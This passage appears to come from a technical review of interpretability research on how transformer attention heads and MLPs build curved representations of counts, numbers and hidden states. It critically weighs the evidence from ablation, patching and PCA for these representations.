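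For example, take three averages at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which form a right-angled path, and three heads whose query matrices map them onto a line in different ways:

| Positions of the three values after the query matrix | Twist | Ordinality |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 5 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Twist is zero for the head in the top row, which has straightened the path completely, and for any head that rotates a curve without distorting it. In Haiku, however, "twisting" means turning the count curve to line up with the line-width curve, which a head can do by rotation alone. The score therefore measures a different operation from the one Gurnee and colleagues described. It also leaves out the OV circuit, so it concerns only where a head attends.

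The highest twist of any head varied widely between variables and models:

| Variable | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Indentation | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table rows | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Numeric magnitude | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

In Qwen3-4B, the heads that twisted indentation most had an ordinality of at least 0.77, while those that twisted numeric magnitude most had at most 0.23. Bassi and Tomar conclude that the indentation heads rearrange the values in an orderly way and the numeric heads don't. The contrast is useful, but indentation has only six values, and a random order of six values would score 0.77 or higher about one time in ten.

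The paper suggests that Qwen's high scores may come from its rotary position encoding, which marks token positions by rotating queries and keys. That is unlikely, because the Gemma-2 models use rotary encoding too.

The unusually long vectors that many transformers build at the first token might explain the scores instead. In Qwen's middle layers, the first component's share of the variance jumps to nearly 100 percent for both indentation and table rows. The first token usually has indentation 0 in a Python file and belongs to row 0 in a table. If the samples include first tokens, a few such vectors could move the average for the value 0 far from the other averages. A query matrix that shrinks this direction would greatly change the relative distances and so receive a high twist, without computing anything about indentation. Leaving out the first token of each text would test this.

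### Present from the start or built by heads?

Bassi and Tomar distinguish between representations that exist from the embedding onwards and those that heads construct. A representation is present from the start if the average embeddings already trace the path; otherwise, the heads or MLPs must build it.

They place bracket depth in the first group because its twist is low and one component already accounts for 65 to 78 percent of the variance at the start of the network. Their explanation is that a token's identity directly encodes its bracket depth. But an opening bracket has the same embedding at depth 3 as at depth 7, so average embeddings can differ between depths only because the mix of tokens differs. This could separate depth 0 from the rest, but it can't provide a general count of open brackets. A model has to compute depth from the preceding brackets, just as it has to compute the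 character count from the preceding tokens.

Indentation and table rows are better candidates for construction, and are more like character counting. For these variables, the first component's share of the variance starts lower and rises through the network, which Bassi and Tomar attribute to attention heads. The rise shows that later layers reorganise the averages, but MLPs could do this too. The path also comes to depend more on a single direction, whereas the heads in Haiku build a curve that spreads into several dimensions.

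Bassi and Tomar also patched the representations, replacing the part of a token's vector that lies in the top three directions of the averages with the same part from a token with a different value. They then reran the probe. For indentation in Gemma-2-9B, its accuracy fell from 95 to 28 percent, while patching three random directions changed it by only 0.1 points. So most of the information the probe uses lies in the top three directions. They acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether the model itself uses these directions, because they didn't measure its predictions.

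### Three countdown heads in Llama

Dunefsky and colleagues come closest to testing how heads work together in an open model. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write a sentence of a given length that ends in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, Llama's sentence almost always had exactly the requested length. At 24 words, its median error was under four words.

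They first located the target length by patching. For pairs of prompts with different target lengths, they copied vectors from the run with the shorter target into the run with the longer one. If Llama then favoured the final word at the earlier position, the copied vector must have carried the length. Copying the vector at "-word", the token after the number, worked from about layer 4 to layer 18, then its effect dropped sharply. Later tokens therefore seem to read the length from "-word" at layer 18.

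In that layer, only three heads, L18H24, L18H28 and L18H30, wrote a noticeable amount based on "-word". L18H28 writes most in the early part of the sentence, L18H24's output starts to grow around the middle, and L18H30 is strongest at the end. The total size of their outputs peaks just before the target length in both short and long sentences.

The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave Llama two random strings of equal length and let it continue a third. They replaced the vectors at the delimiters after the first two strings with vectors from a prompt with shorter strings, and Llama ended the third string at about the shorter length. So the delimiters store the length of the strings before them, much as newlines in Haiku store the length of a line.

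The geometry also resembles that of Haiku's boundary heads. The keys at the delimiters form a curve as the string length changes, and the queries form a similar curve as the position in the current string changes. For L18H24 and L18H30, a query is most similar to the key whose length matches the current position. For L18H28, the most similar key has a somewhat longer length, which explains why this head responds earlier. The similarities between queries and keys show ringing.

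All three heads belong to a group of eight that share the same keys and values, so any difference in where they attend must come from their query matrices. Haiku's boundary heads also respond at different distances from the end, but in Llama it is clear which part of the head causes the difference.

Dunefsky and colleagues don't examine the shape of the heads' summed output, but one can infer part of it from the formula for attention. Let $y$ be the value vector at "-word", which the three heads share. It stays fixed as Llama writes the sentence, because a token can't receive information from later ones. At output position $t$, the part of the three outputs that comes from "-word" is

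$$\alpha_{24}(t)\,W_O^{24}y + \alpha_{28}(t)\,W_O^{28}y + \alpha_{30}(t)\,W_O^{30}y .$$

Each head's term points in a fixed direction, and its length is proportional to the head's attention weight, so the staggered output sizes reflect staggered responses. If the three write directions are linearly independent, the sum traces a straight line only if all three responses are affine functions of one common function. In the published curves, L18H24's response grows well before L18H30's reaches its maximum, which doesn't look like that case, so the sum should bend.

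This prediction has not been measured directly. The published curves are medians over many sentences, nobody has reported the angles between the write directions, and the formula leaves out what the heads read from other tokens. With open weights, researchers could check the prediction by adding the three vectors at each position, then removing one head to see whether the path loses the expected bend. The interventions by Dunefsky and colleagues changed the stored lengths but not the heads.

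Even a successful check would concern only the countdown, which corresponds to the later comparison in Haiku, and wouldn't explain how Llama tracks its current position. That position is already present in the queries at layer 18, and Dunefsky and colleagues didn't trace its origin to earlier heads.

To test how widely Llama uses the countdown, the researchers built probes from the attention output of layer 18 and ran them on 10,000 samples of general text and 5,000 chat conversations. The probes responded near the ends of DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes, cells in text tables and tweets quoted in news articles. The researchers picked these examples by hand from the strongest responses, so the examples show the range of uses but not how often the probes respond to something else. The probes also use the output of the whole attention layer, not just the three heads.

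Two of the three researchers, Gurnee and Ameisen, also led the Haiku study. They present the match as evidence that different models share the mechanism. The two models compare position with length in closely similar ways, but the evidence covers only those two.

### When the curve forms during training

Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text with one fixed line width. Partway through training, an ordered path of character counts abruptly appeared, and the model began to place line breaks accurately at about the same time.

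Chaudhari then removed the subspace containing the count at different stages of training. Early on, this had no effect. As the path formed and approached its final shape, removing the subspace increased the loss more and more and made the model less likely to predict a line break.

The lack of an effect early in training is expected, since the model can't yet place line breaks. The growing effect shows that the trained model depends on this subspace. But ablation removes the count whether it lies on a curve or a line, so the result doesn't show that the model needs the curvature.

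The abrupt change resembles an escape from a saddle point, a region where the loss is nearly flat but slopes downward in a few directions. Chaudhari found a temporary downward direction and low-rank changes to the attention matrices, which means training altered them in only a few directions. Starting from smaller initial weights delayed the transition. The low-rank changes don't show that several heads contribute. We would expect them if a few heads each learned to write along one new direction, but a single head could equally produce them.

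Chaudhari's experiment uses a fixed line width, so it covers half of the test suggested earlier for why count curves exist. The other half would be to train the same small model on many line widths and see whether its path curves more strongly.

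## Do circuits for arithmetic and hidden-state tracking also combine heads this way?

Researchers have also found circles, helices and more intricate shapes in transformers that add numbers or track a hidden state. Haiku's count curve seems to come mainly from adding the outputs of staggered heads, but in arithmetic and hidden-state tracking the shapes come mostly from the inputs, the attention weights and the MLPs.

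### Multiplying angles with attention

Modular addition wraps around after a fixed number $P$, as hours do on a clock, where $10 + 3 = 1$. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with $P = 113$. Each prompt consists of $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and the network predicts the sum from its vector at the equals sign. The network has four attention heads and an MLP with 512 hidden units, but no normalisation.

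The number embeddings already contain circles, learned in training, before any attention head acts on them. When Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to these embeddings, only six frequencies had noticeable strength, and later parts of the network used five of them. For each of these frequencies $k$, the embedding of $a$ contains the coordinates $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$, with $w = 2\pi k/113$.

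To find the sum, the network needs the angle $w(a+b)$, which it can get from the identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

Unlike a fixed linear map, an attention head can multiply a function of $a$ by a function of $b$ if its attention weights and its sources both depend on the input.

The heads in this network give the equals sign itself less than half a percent of their attention on average, so each has two sources, $y(a)$ and $y(b)$. Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on $a$ is close to

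$$A = \tfrac12 + \gamma\,(\cos wa - \cos wb),$$

if one measures the angles from a suitable starting point. The head's output is then

$$\tfrac12\big[y(a) + y(b)\big] + \gamma\,(\cos wa - \cos wb)\,\big[y(a) - y(b)\big].$$

If one coordinate of $y(a)$ is $\sin wa$, the second term contributes

$$\gamma\big[\tfrac12 \sin 2wa + \tfrac12 \sin 2wb - \sin w(a+b)\big]$$

to that coordinate. The sine of the sum appears directly, together with two terms that each depend on only one of the numbers. In the cosine coordinate, the same calculation gives $\cos w(a+b)$ mixed with $\cos w(a-b)$, so the MLP still has to separate them.

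Softmax plays a different role here than it does in staggered heads, whose responses level off. A linear function of the scores explains 97.5 percent of the variance in these attention weights, and substituting it for softmax slightly lowered the test loss. The bend comes from multiplying the weight by a source that also changes. (The linear formula can't be exact everywhere, since for one head it gives weights from −0.09 to 1.09.)

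Only two of the four heads form products like this, each at a single frequency. The other two have nearly identical OV circuits and opposite attention patterns. When one puts weight $A$ on $a$, the other puts about $1-A$ on it, so their outputs add up to

$$A\,y(a) + (1-A)\,y(b) + (1-A)\,y(a) + A\,y(b) = y(a) + y(b).$$

Each of the two heads distorts the circles, and adding their outputs removes the distortion, whereas in Haiku adding the heads' outputs creates the bend. Nanda and colleagues think the two heads exist to amplify the embeddings, which a training penalty on large weights keeps small.

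For three of the five frequencies, the MLP therefore receives almost entirely plain sums of the two embeddings and has to compute the products itself. Afterward, a single sine or cosine of $w(a+b)$ explains 93 to 98 percent of the variance along each direction that the output layer reads.

The output layer then scores each candidate answer $c$ by summing $\cos w(a+b-c)$ over the five frequencies. One frequency isn't enough because some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At $k=14$, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at $k=35$ the same answer scores −0.990.

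### Averaging angles and leaving the rest to the MLP

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on addition modulo $P = 59$, one with ordinary attention and one with every attention weight fixed at the same value so that attention couldn't multiply. Both learned circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first network multiplies sines and cosines, a method they call the Clock. The second uses a method they call the Pizza, in which attention averages the two inputs' embeddings and the MLP does the remaining computation.

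Both methods can be worked through on a 12-hour clock, for the sum $10 + 3$. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees, at the point $(0.50, -0.87)$, and 3 is at 90 degrees, at $(0, 1)$. The Clock uses the two identities:

$$\cos = 0.50 \times 0 - (-0.87) \times 1 = 0.87, \qquad \sin = -0.87 \times 0 + 0.50 \times 1 = 0.50 .$$

This point is at 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock.

The Pizza starts from the midpoint of the two points, $(0.25, 0.067)$, which is at 15 degrees. Doubling this angle gives the answer. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 30 degrees again. An MLP can treat opposite points alike by taking absolute values, which two ReLU units can compute. For a midpoint $(m_1, m_2)$, Zhong and colleagues give the formulas

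$$|m_1| - |m_2| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|m_1 + m_2| - |m_1 - m_2|}{\sqrt2},$$

which approximate the cosine and sine of the doubled angle, multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. For $10+3$ they give $(0.183, 0.095)$, a point at 27 degrees. The nearest hour is 1, so the answer is correct despite the approximation.

The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the two numbers. It is 0.26 for 10 and 3 but zero for numbers opposite each other, so the Pizza can't distinguish $1+7$ from $2+8$ on this circle. Trained networks compensate for this by using several circles with different frequencies. With only one circle left in its embeddings, the constant-attention network answered 33 percent of sums correctly, and with three it answered 91 percent.

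On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in this network's output scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 percent. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that blended learned and constant attention. As the share of learned attention increased, the networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

In the Pizza algorithm, the heads add no curvature of their own. If $b$ stays fixed while $a$ goes around its circle, the midpoint goes around a circle half as large. All the non-linearity needed to compute the sum from the midpoint comes from the MLP.

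Later work has questioned how different the two methods are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) groups the neurons that belong to each learned representation and compares hundreds of circuits. It concludes that constant and learned attention lead to the same algorithm, with geometrically equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining partial information about it at several periods.

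These findings don't establish where the multiplication happens, because attention can multiply only when it is learned, not constant. But the network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses both methods. One pair of its heads forms products, as in the Clock, and the other pair adds the embeddings, as in the Pizza.

Transformers don't always form circles either. By a strict criterion, Zhong and colleagues classed as circular 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, in models trained on ordinary addition, the tokenizer determines whether circles form reliably. If an answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute sums modulo 1,000, and circles appear. If it takes one token, whether circles appear depends on the optimizer,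 the procedure that updates the weights.

### Number helices in language models

Ordinary language models also learn to add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each number is a single token in all three models, which answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of the sums correctly, respectively.

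Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a number's vector with nine functions: the number itself, and a sine and cosine at each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix. The functions with period 10 track the last digit, and those with period 2 track whether the number is even.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on one sum and replaced the vector at the first number with the fitted vector for a different number. They then measured how much this raised the score (logit) of the answer that fits the new number:

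| Replacement vector | Increase in score at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Actual vector for the other number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the linear part | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 |

The polynomial also describes a smooth curve with nine functions, but it had less than half the effect of the helix, so GPT-J depends on the periodic pattern and not just on a smooth, ordered path. But the principal components worked better than the helix for integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$. The vectors must therefore contain information about numbers that these tasks use and the helix leaves out.

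Each number's helix appears at its own token, so GPT-J doesn't need to combine information from several tokens to build it. The helix fit was much better after layer 0 than on the raw embeddings. Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't determine whether the heads or the MLP in that layer caused the improvement.

GPT-J then has to bring the two helices together. Patching 20 of its 448 heads at the last token achieved 84 percent of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20, mostly in layers 9 to 14, attend to $a$ and $b$ and copy their helices to the last token. With fixed attention weights, these heads would pass the curves on without creating them.

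The fits support this account. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled these eleven heads as writing a helix for $a$ plus a helix for $b$, with no products of the two. They modelled four other heads as writing both of those helices plus one for $a+b$, and the last five as writing only the $a+b$ helix. These simplified outputs kept almost 80 percent of the effect of the real ones. Most of what the eleven copying heads contribute therefore seems to need no multiplication, although the rest could involve some.

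The MLPs do most of the computation. Those in layers 14 to 18 read the helices for $a$ and $b$ and write one for $a+b$, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs achieved 95 percent of the effect of patching all of them. The five heads that write only the helix for $a+b$ are in late layers and get it from earlier MLPs. The four heads with mixed roles may help build that helix.

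Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs build the new helix using the same trigonometric identities as the Clock, but they couldn't isolate that step. The helix for $a+b$ fits Llama less well than the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of their input, may use a different method.

The split between MLPs and attention layers may also differ between models. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that earlier work on a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL found that MLPs use low-frequency waves to approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers use high-frequency waves to do modular arithmetic. Attention would then do more of the computation than it does in GPT-J.

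Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether a line could replace the helix. They fitted one to GPT-J's vectors for numbers with an $R^2$ of 0.997 and added numbers by adding their positions on it. This gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time for sums below 100, compared with over 80 percent for GPT-J itself. On numbers from 0 to 99, an $R^2$ of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is too large for exact addition. The linear part of GPT-J's vectors therefore isn't precise enough, but a model trained to rely on a line might make it more precise.

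Similar shapes occur in other models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found wave-like representations of numbers throughout the layers of six models from three families. The numbers appeared in ordinary sentences, so the pattern is probably not specific to arithmetic prompts, but probing whole layers can't show which heads or MLPs produce it.

### Tracking a hidden state

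A hidden Markov model generates tokens from a state that an observer can't see. The state changes at random, and each state makes some tokens more likely than others. To predict the next token well, an observer has to track the probability of each state.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) trains one-layer transformers on Mess3, a family of hidden Markov models with three states and three tokens, one for each state. At each step, the model moves to each of the other two states with probability $\rho$ and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the new state's token with probability $q$ and each of the other tokens with probability $(1-q)/2$.

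An observer's beliefs about the state consist of three probabilities that add up to one, so each set of beliefs is a point in a triangle. The points for all possible token sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) showed that a linear map can recover such patterns from a transformer's vectors. Piotrowski and colleagues then investigated how attention and the MLP produce them.

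The exact method is recursive. After each token, the observer works out how the state may have changed, multiplies each state's probability by how likely that state was to emit the token, and rescales the results to add up to one. A single attention layer can't feed one result into the next step. It can only add up contributions from all the tokens at once. Piotrowski and colleagues predict that it computes what they call constrained beliefs,

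$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \zeta^{\,d-s}\,\delta(z_s), \qquad \zeta = 1 - 3\rho .$$

Here $\pi$ gives each state a probability of one third, $z_s$ is the token at position $s$, and $\delta(z)$ is the change in belief after seeing only token $z$. A token's influence shrinks by a factor of $\zeta$ at each step because the state may change.

Suppose $\rho = 0.15$ and $q = 0.6$, which gives $\zeta = 0.55$. One token of the first kind then raises the probability of the first state from 0.33 to 0.60. After a second such token, the sum gives 0.75 and the exact method gives 0.73. If the same token keeps appearing, the sum approaches 0.93, while the exact probability approaches 0.82. The sum is too high because it counts each repeated token in full, even though the earlier ones had already made the first state more likely.

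The trained networks behaved much as the formula predicts. The OV map turned the three tokens into vectors pointing to the corners of a triangle. The attention weights fell off with distance $n$ as $\zeta^n$ and hardly depended on which tokens were in the text. After attention, the vectors formed the predicted fractal, and the MLP stretched and compressed it into the fractal of exact beliefs.

A head in this circuit combines three kinds of source vector that don't lie on a line, so its output fills part of a plane. But its attention weights are nearly fixed at each position, which makes its output almost linear in the tokens, so the MLP has to provide the non-linear part of the update.

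### When one head isn't enough

If $\rho$ is greater than one third, $\zeta$ is negative. At $\rho = 0.5$, for example, the state changes at every step, so evidence for the first state now is evidence against it at the next step. The factors for the current token and the three before it are

$$1,\quad -0.5,\quad 0.25,\quad -0.125 .$$

One head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative, but two heads can if their OV circuits write in opposite directions. One attends to tokens an even number of steps back and writes $\delta(z)$, and the other attends to those an odd number back and writes $-\delta(z)$. Piotrowski and colleagues found this arrangement in trained two-head networks. Single-head networks represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted the next token less well.

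This task clearly needs several heads, but not to create curvature. For any one token, both heads write along the same line, and the second supplies a negative sign without adding a new direction. A circuit's need for several heads therefore isn't evidence that they curve its representation.

The networks were very small, with 64-dimensional vectors and sequences of at most ten tokens. The formula matched best for $q$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and it gave the wrong sign for the embeddings at the first two positions. Beliefs about three states fit in two dimensions. With $\rho = 0.15$ and $q = 0.6$, the first two principal components after the MLP explained only 77 percent of the variance, so the final vectors must contain more than a flat copy of the triangle.

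*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) extends this work to another task. The only attention layer that contributes sums token embeddings with weights fixed by position, much as in Mess3. The belief after attention takes only three values, while the exact belief takes five, so the weighted sum again only approximates the correct answer.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trains a model on text that is closer to ordinary language, with eight hidden states arranged in a ring, and recovers a noisy version of the exact beliefs with a linear map. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies agents that influence each other and reports that transformers store beliefs about each agent separately and rely on them for prediction. Both results concern the residual stream as a whole, so they don't show how individual heads combine.

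The table summarises where the shape comes from in each circuit.

| Circuit | Inputs | Attention weights | Sum of heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition with learned attention | Circles for $a$ and $b$ | Multiply some sines and cosines | Cancels distortion in one pair of heads | Complete the circle for $a+b$ |
| Modular addition with constant attention | Circles for $a$ and $b$ | Add no bend | Averages the circles | Create the circle for $a+b$ |
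| Addition in GPT-J | Helices for $a$ and $b$, clearer after layer 0 | No clear role in bending | Brings the helices together | Build most of the helix for $a+b$ |
| Hidden-state tracking in Mess3 | One direction per token | Fade with distance | Allows negative factors when $\rho > 1/3$ | Warp the sum into exact beliefs |

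## How strong is the evidence that the sum of heads causes the curve?

The explanation of Haiku's count curve combines three claims: later layers use the subspace that contains the curve, particular heads supply the count, and the curve bends because those heads respond at different points in the line. Gurnee and colleagues tested the first claim by changing the subspace and recording the model's predictions. Their evidence about the heads comes from weights, attention patterns and an experiment with misleading text. Their evidence about the bend comes from plots of averages and their successful prediction that more boundary heads exist.

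### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the subspace, Gurnee and colleagues computed the top $k$ principal components of the 150 count averages. At one early layer, they zeroed the part of the vectors lying in those directions. For comparison, they removed $k$ random directions instead. They measured the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. Removing the count subspace had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a newline.

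Random directions are a weak control because a few of them out of thousands contain almost none of the variance in the residual stream. Removing any subspace with high variance might do more harm than removing random directions. The contrast between newlines and other tokens is more convincing, since general damage would have raised the loss on ordinary words too. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a subspace can also carry unrelated features, but consider this less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token, which leaves little room for other features in the same directions. When Todd and colleagues ran a similar ablation on Llama-3.1-8B, removing three random directions hardly affected line breaking.

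The second experiment changes the count instead of deleting it. The last line of the aluminum prompt is 42 characters long. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average vector for the original count and added the average for another count $c$:

$$x' = x - \mu(42) + \mu(c).$$

They did this at three adjacent early layers and on the last two tokens, "also" and "called". To keep the two consistent, they set the count at "also" six characters lower than at "called", although the true difference is seven, including the space. With a line width of 50, a space and "aluminum" fit if the count is at most 41, or at most 40 if a full stop has to fit too. So substituting a low enough count should make the model continue the line instead of breaking it.

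The substitution changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when it covered only the six main dimensions of the count curve. This is good evidence that later layers read the count from these dimensions, although it comes from a single prompt.

Replacing $\mu(42)$ with $\mu(30)$ moves the vector along the curve, but also along the direction from which a linear probe reads the count. A model that used only that direction would respond in the same way, so the replacement doesn't show that the model needs the curve. To separate the two, one could change the vector's position along the probe direction while keeping the other five dimensions fixed, then do the reverse.

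Gurnee and colleagues repeated both experiments on the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining. As before, removing the subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a newline. Replacing the last token's component in this subspace with the average for a different number of remaining characters changed the newline prediction. These results support the proposed later part of the circuit, where Haiku compares the count with the line width. Like the earlier experiments, they come from altering the summed representation, without changing the individual boundary heads.

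### Could the substitution work through another pathway?

Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda warned in 2024 that patching a subspace can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Bassi and Tomar cite this warning as a caveat to their own patching experiments.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose one coordinate, $p$, follows the count but no later layer reads it. Another coordinate, $q$, is always zero in ordinary text, but later layers would react if it changed. An experimenter patches a vector at $(p,q) = (1,0)$ with the value from a second vector at $(5,0)$, along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The two vectors differ by $4/\sqrt2$ in that direction, so patching adds $(2,2)$ to the first and produces $(3,2)$. The output changes because $q$ is now 2, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to represent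 the count.

The Haiku substitution is less vulnerable to this problem. In the example, the averages differ only in $p$, so their first principal component points along $p$, and patching in that direction leaves $q$ at zero. The six Haiku directions likewise come from differences between averages of real activations. Gurnee and colleagues also substituted the entire average vector, which doesn't require choosing a subspace.

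Some doubt remains because the averages for large counts may also carry information about long lines. Substituting $\mu(120)$ also pairs a count of 120 with a line width of 50, which never happens in correctly wrapped text. Small changes around a count of 42 are therefore more informative than large ones. One could also compute the averages separately for each line width and substitute only those from the same width.

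### Misleading the heads with inserted characters

To examine the heads themselves, Gurnee and colleagues looked for unusual text in which they behave differently. At a newline, some of the heads normally attend to the previous newline, but in git diffs, which list changes between two versions of a file, they attend to the character pair @@. This pair marks off information at the start of a line, so it makes sense to measure the line from somewhere other than the newline.

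The researchers then inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length. The heads divided their attention between the previous newline and @@, and Haiku's newline prediction became less reliable. The researchers call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

For comparison, they inserted 180 different two-character sequences at the same positions, half of them made of a repeated character. Most insertions changed the newline's probability only moderately from its original 0.79, and the newline usually remained the most likely next token. Whether the character was repeated made no clear difference. A few sequences, most of them related to code or delimiters, such as `@@`, `}}` or `||`, strongly disrupted the prediction. Sequences that changed the newline's probability more also tended to change the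 heads' attention more.

The illusion also appeared when the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, regardless of the order of the answer choices. When the text after @@ was itself longer than the alternative, Haiku chose the alternative as shorter, as expected if it measured length from @@ onwards.

These results support the claim that particular heads supply a length that Haiku uses, and unlike the plots, they come from changing the input. But the affected heads act at newline tokens, where the model measures the line that has just ended. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about line width than about the count in the current line, and the two rely on partly different heads. It is also unclear which way the prediction should move. If @@ made the width seem too small, the current line would appear to have overrun it, which doesn't happen in correctly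 wrapped text.

The correlation could also arise because code delimiters lead Haiku to predict code, where many lines end well before the maximum width. This could both lower the newline probability and change the heads' attention, without the change in attention causing the drop. One could test this by inserting @@ while forcing the affected heads to keep their original attention patterns, with no weight on the inserted characters. If the newline probability returned to about 0.79, the change in the heads' attention would be responsible for the drop.

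### Arches and waves from PCA

The evidence for the bend relies mainly on PCA plots, which often show arches and waves for any data with a gradual order. Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes studied it using 2005 votes in the US House of Representatives, in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008). They compared how 401 members voted on 669 roll calls and mapped the members so that those who voted alike were close together. They gave less weight to large distances, which are less informative than small ones. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party, and PCA on the votes gave a similar picture.

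To explain the shape, they placed each politician at a point $t$ between 0 and 1 on a political scale. Each bill has a random cut-point on this scale, and politicians on opposite sides of it vote differently. Each bill behaves like an attention head with its own write direction and a response that jumps at the cut-point. The model is a version of staggered heads with hundreds of heads instead of five.

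With many evenly spread cut-points, one can calculate the principal components of the votes. The squared distance between two politicians is proportional to the number of bills that divide them, and therefore to their distance on the scale. Component $k$ is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}\cos(k\pi t),$$

and explains a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The first three components account for 61, 15 and 7 percent, and the first six for 91 percent. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the first two trace a parabola, which is the horseshoe.

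The voting path takes each step at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the votes contain no circles or waves. Yet the path's components are waves, and six of them capture nearly as much variance as the six in Haiku. The waves in Haiku's count curve therefore don't show that the model computes with sines and cosines. The 95 percent figure also doesn't show that the curve occupies only six dimensions, since the voting path has a separate dimension for every bill.

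Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, describe similar waves in neuroscience, where PCA produces them from smooth signals shifted in time. They illustrate the general problem with three very different datasets, one of them a line drawing of a dinosaur, that have the same principal components. They also mention that a method designed to find rotations has found them in data that contain none.

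Even so, PCA can't bend a straight path, and the voting path really does turn in the full space. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a calculation that makes the connection with staggered heads clearer. Suppose each neuron, or each head, has the same response $z(t)$ but shifted by a small amount $\tau_h$. A Taylor expansion of the summed output gives

$$\sum_h u_h\, z(t+\tau_h) \approx z(t)\sum_h u_h + z'(t)\sum_h \tau_h u_h .$$

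The path is straight when all the shifts are equal, because both terms point in the same direction, but when the shifts differ, the second term can point in a different direction and bend the path. The paper treats this extra component as an artefact because the neurons were recorded in different sessions and their timing varied between sessions. In a transformer, all the heads write to the same token during the same run, so the extra component is a real part of the residual stream.

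Sampling errors are a more serious concern. A text that contributes a token to the average for count 41 often contributes one to the average for 45, so the errors in these averages vary smoothly with the count. PCA can produce waves from such errors even if the true path is straight. This matters most for the weaker components, such as the fourth to sixth in Haiku. The remedy is to compute the averages on two separate sets of texts, find the components on one set, and check whether the same bends appear in the other.

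Haiku's ringing is harder to explain as an ordinary horseshoe. On the voting path, the dot product of two centred vectors keeps falling as they move apart, so it stays negative once it becomes negative, whereas in Haiku it becomes positive again. The same pattern appears in the probes and sparse features, so it doesn't depend on a PCA plot. The Fourier account of ringing predicts this pattern but doesn't identify which components of the network build the curve.

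### Averaged outputs and selected heads

Averaging the layer-0 heads' outputs over many prompts hides variation within a head and can make turns look smoother than they are. Suppose a head switches abruptly after five tokens, and token lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 2.5 characters. The character count at which the head switches then varies between lines with a standard deviation of 5.6. Averaging these jumps produces a response that takes about 14 characters to go from 10 to 90 percent of its full change.

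Gurnee and colleagues partly answer this objection by plotting results for three individual prompts with different line widths. The plots show the summed output of the five heads, the separate outputs of four of them, and their attention patterns. The heads move their attention away from the newline at different points in the same text, so averaging didn't create the staggering. However, the plots measure how well each output matches the 150 count probes, not whether it stays on a straight line. A direct check would fit a line to each head's average path and report how much of its output on individual texts lies off that line.

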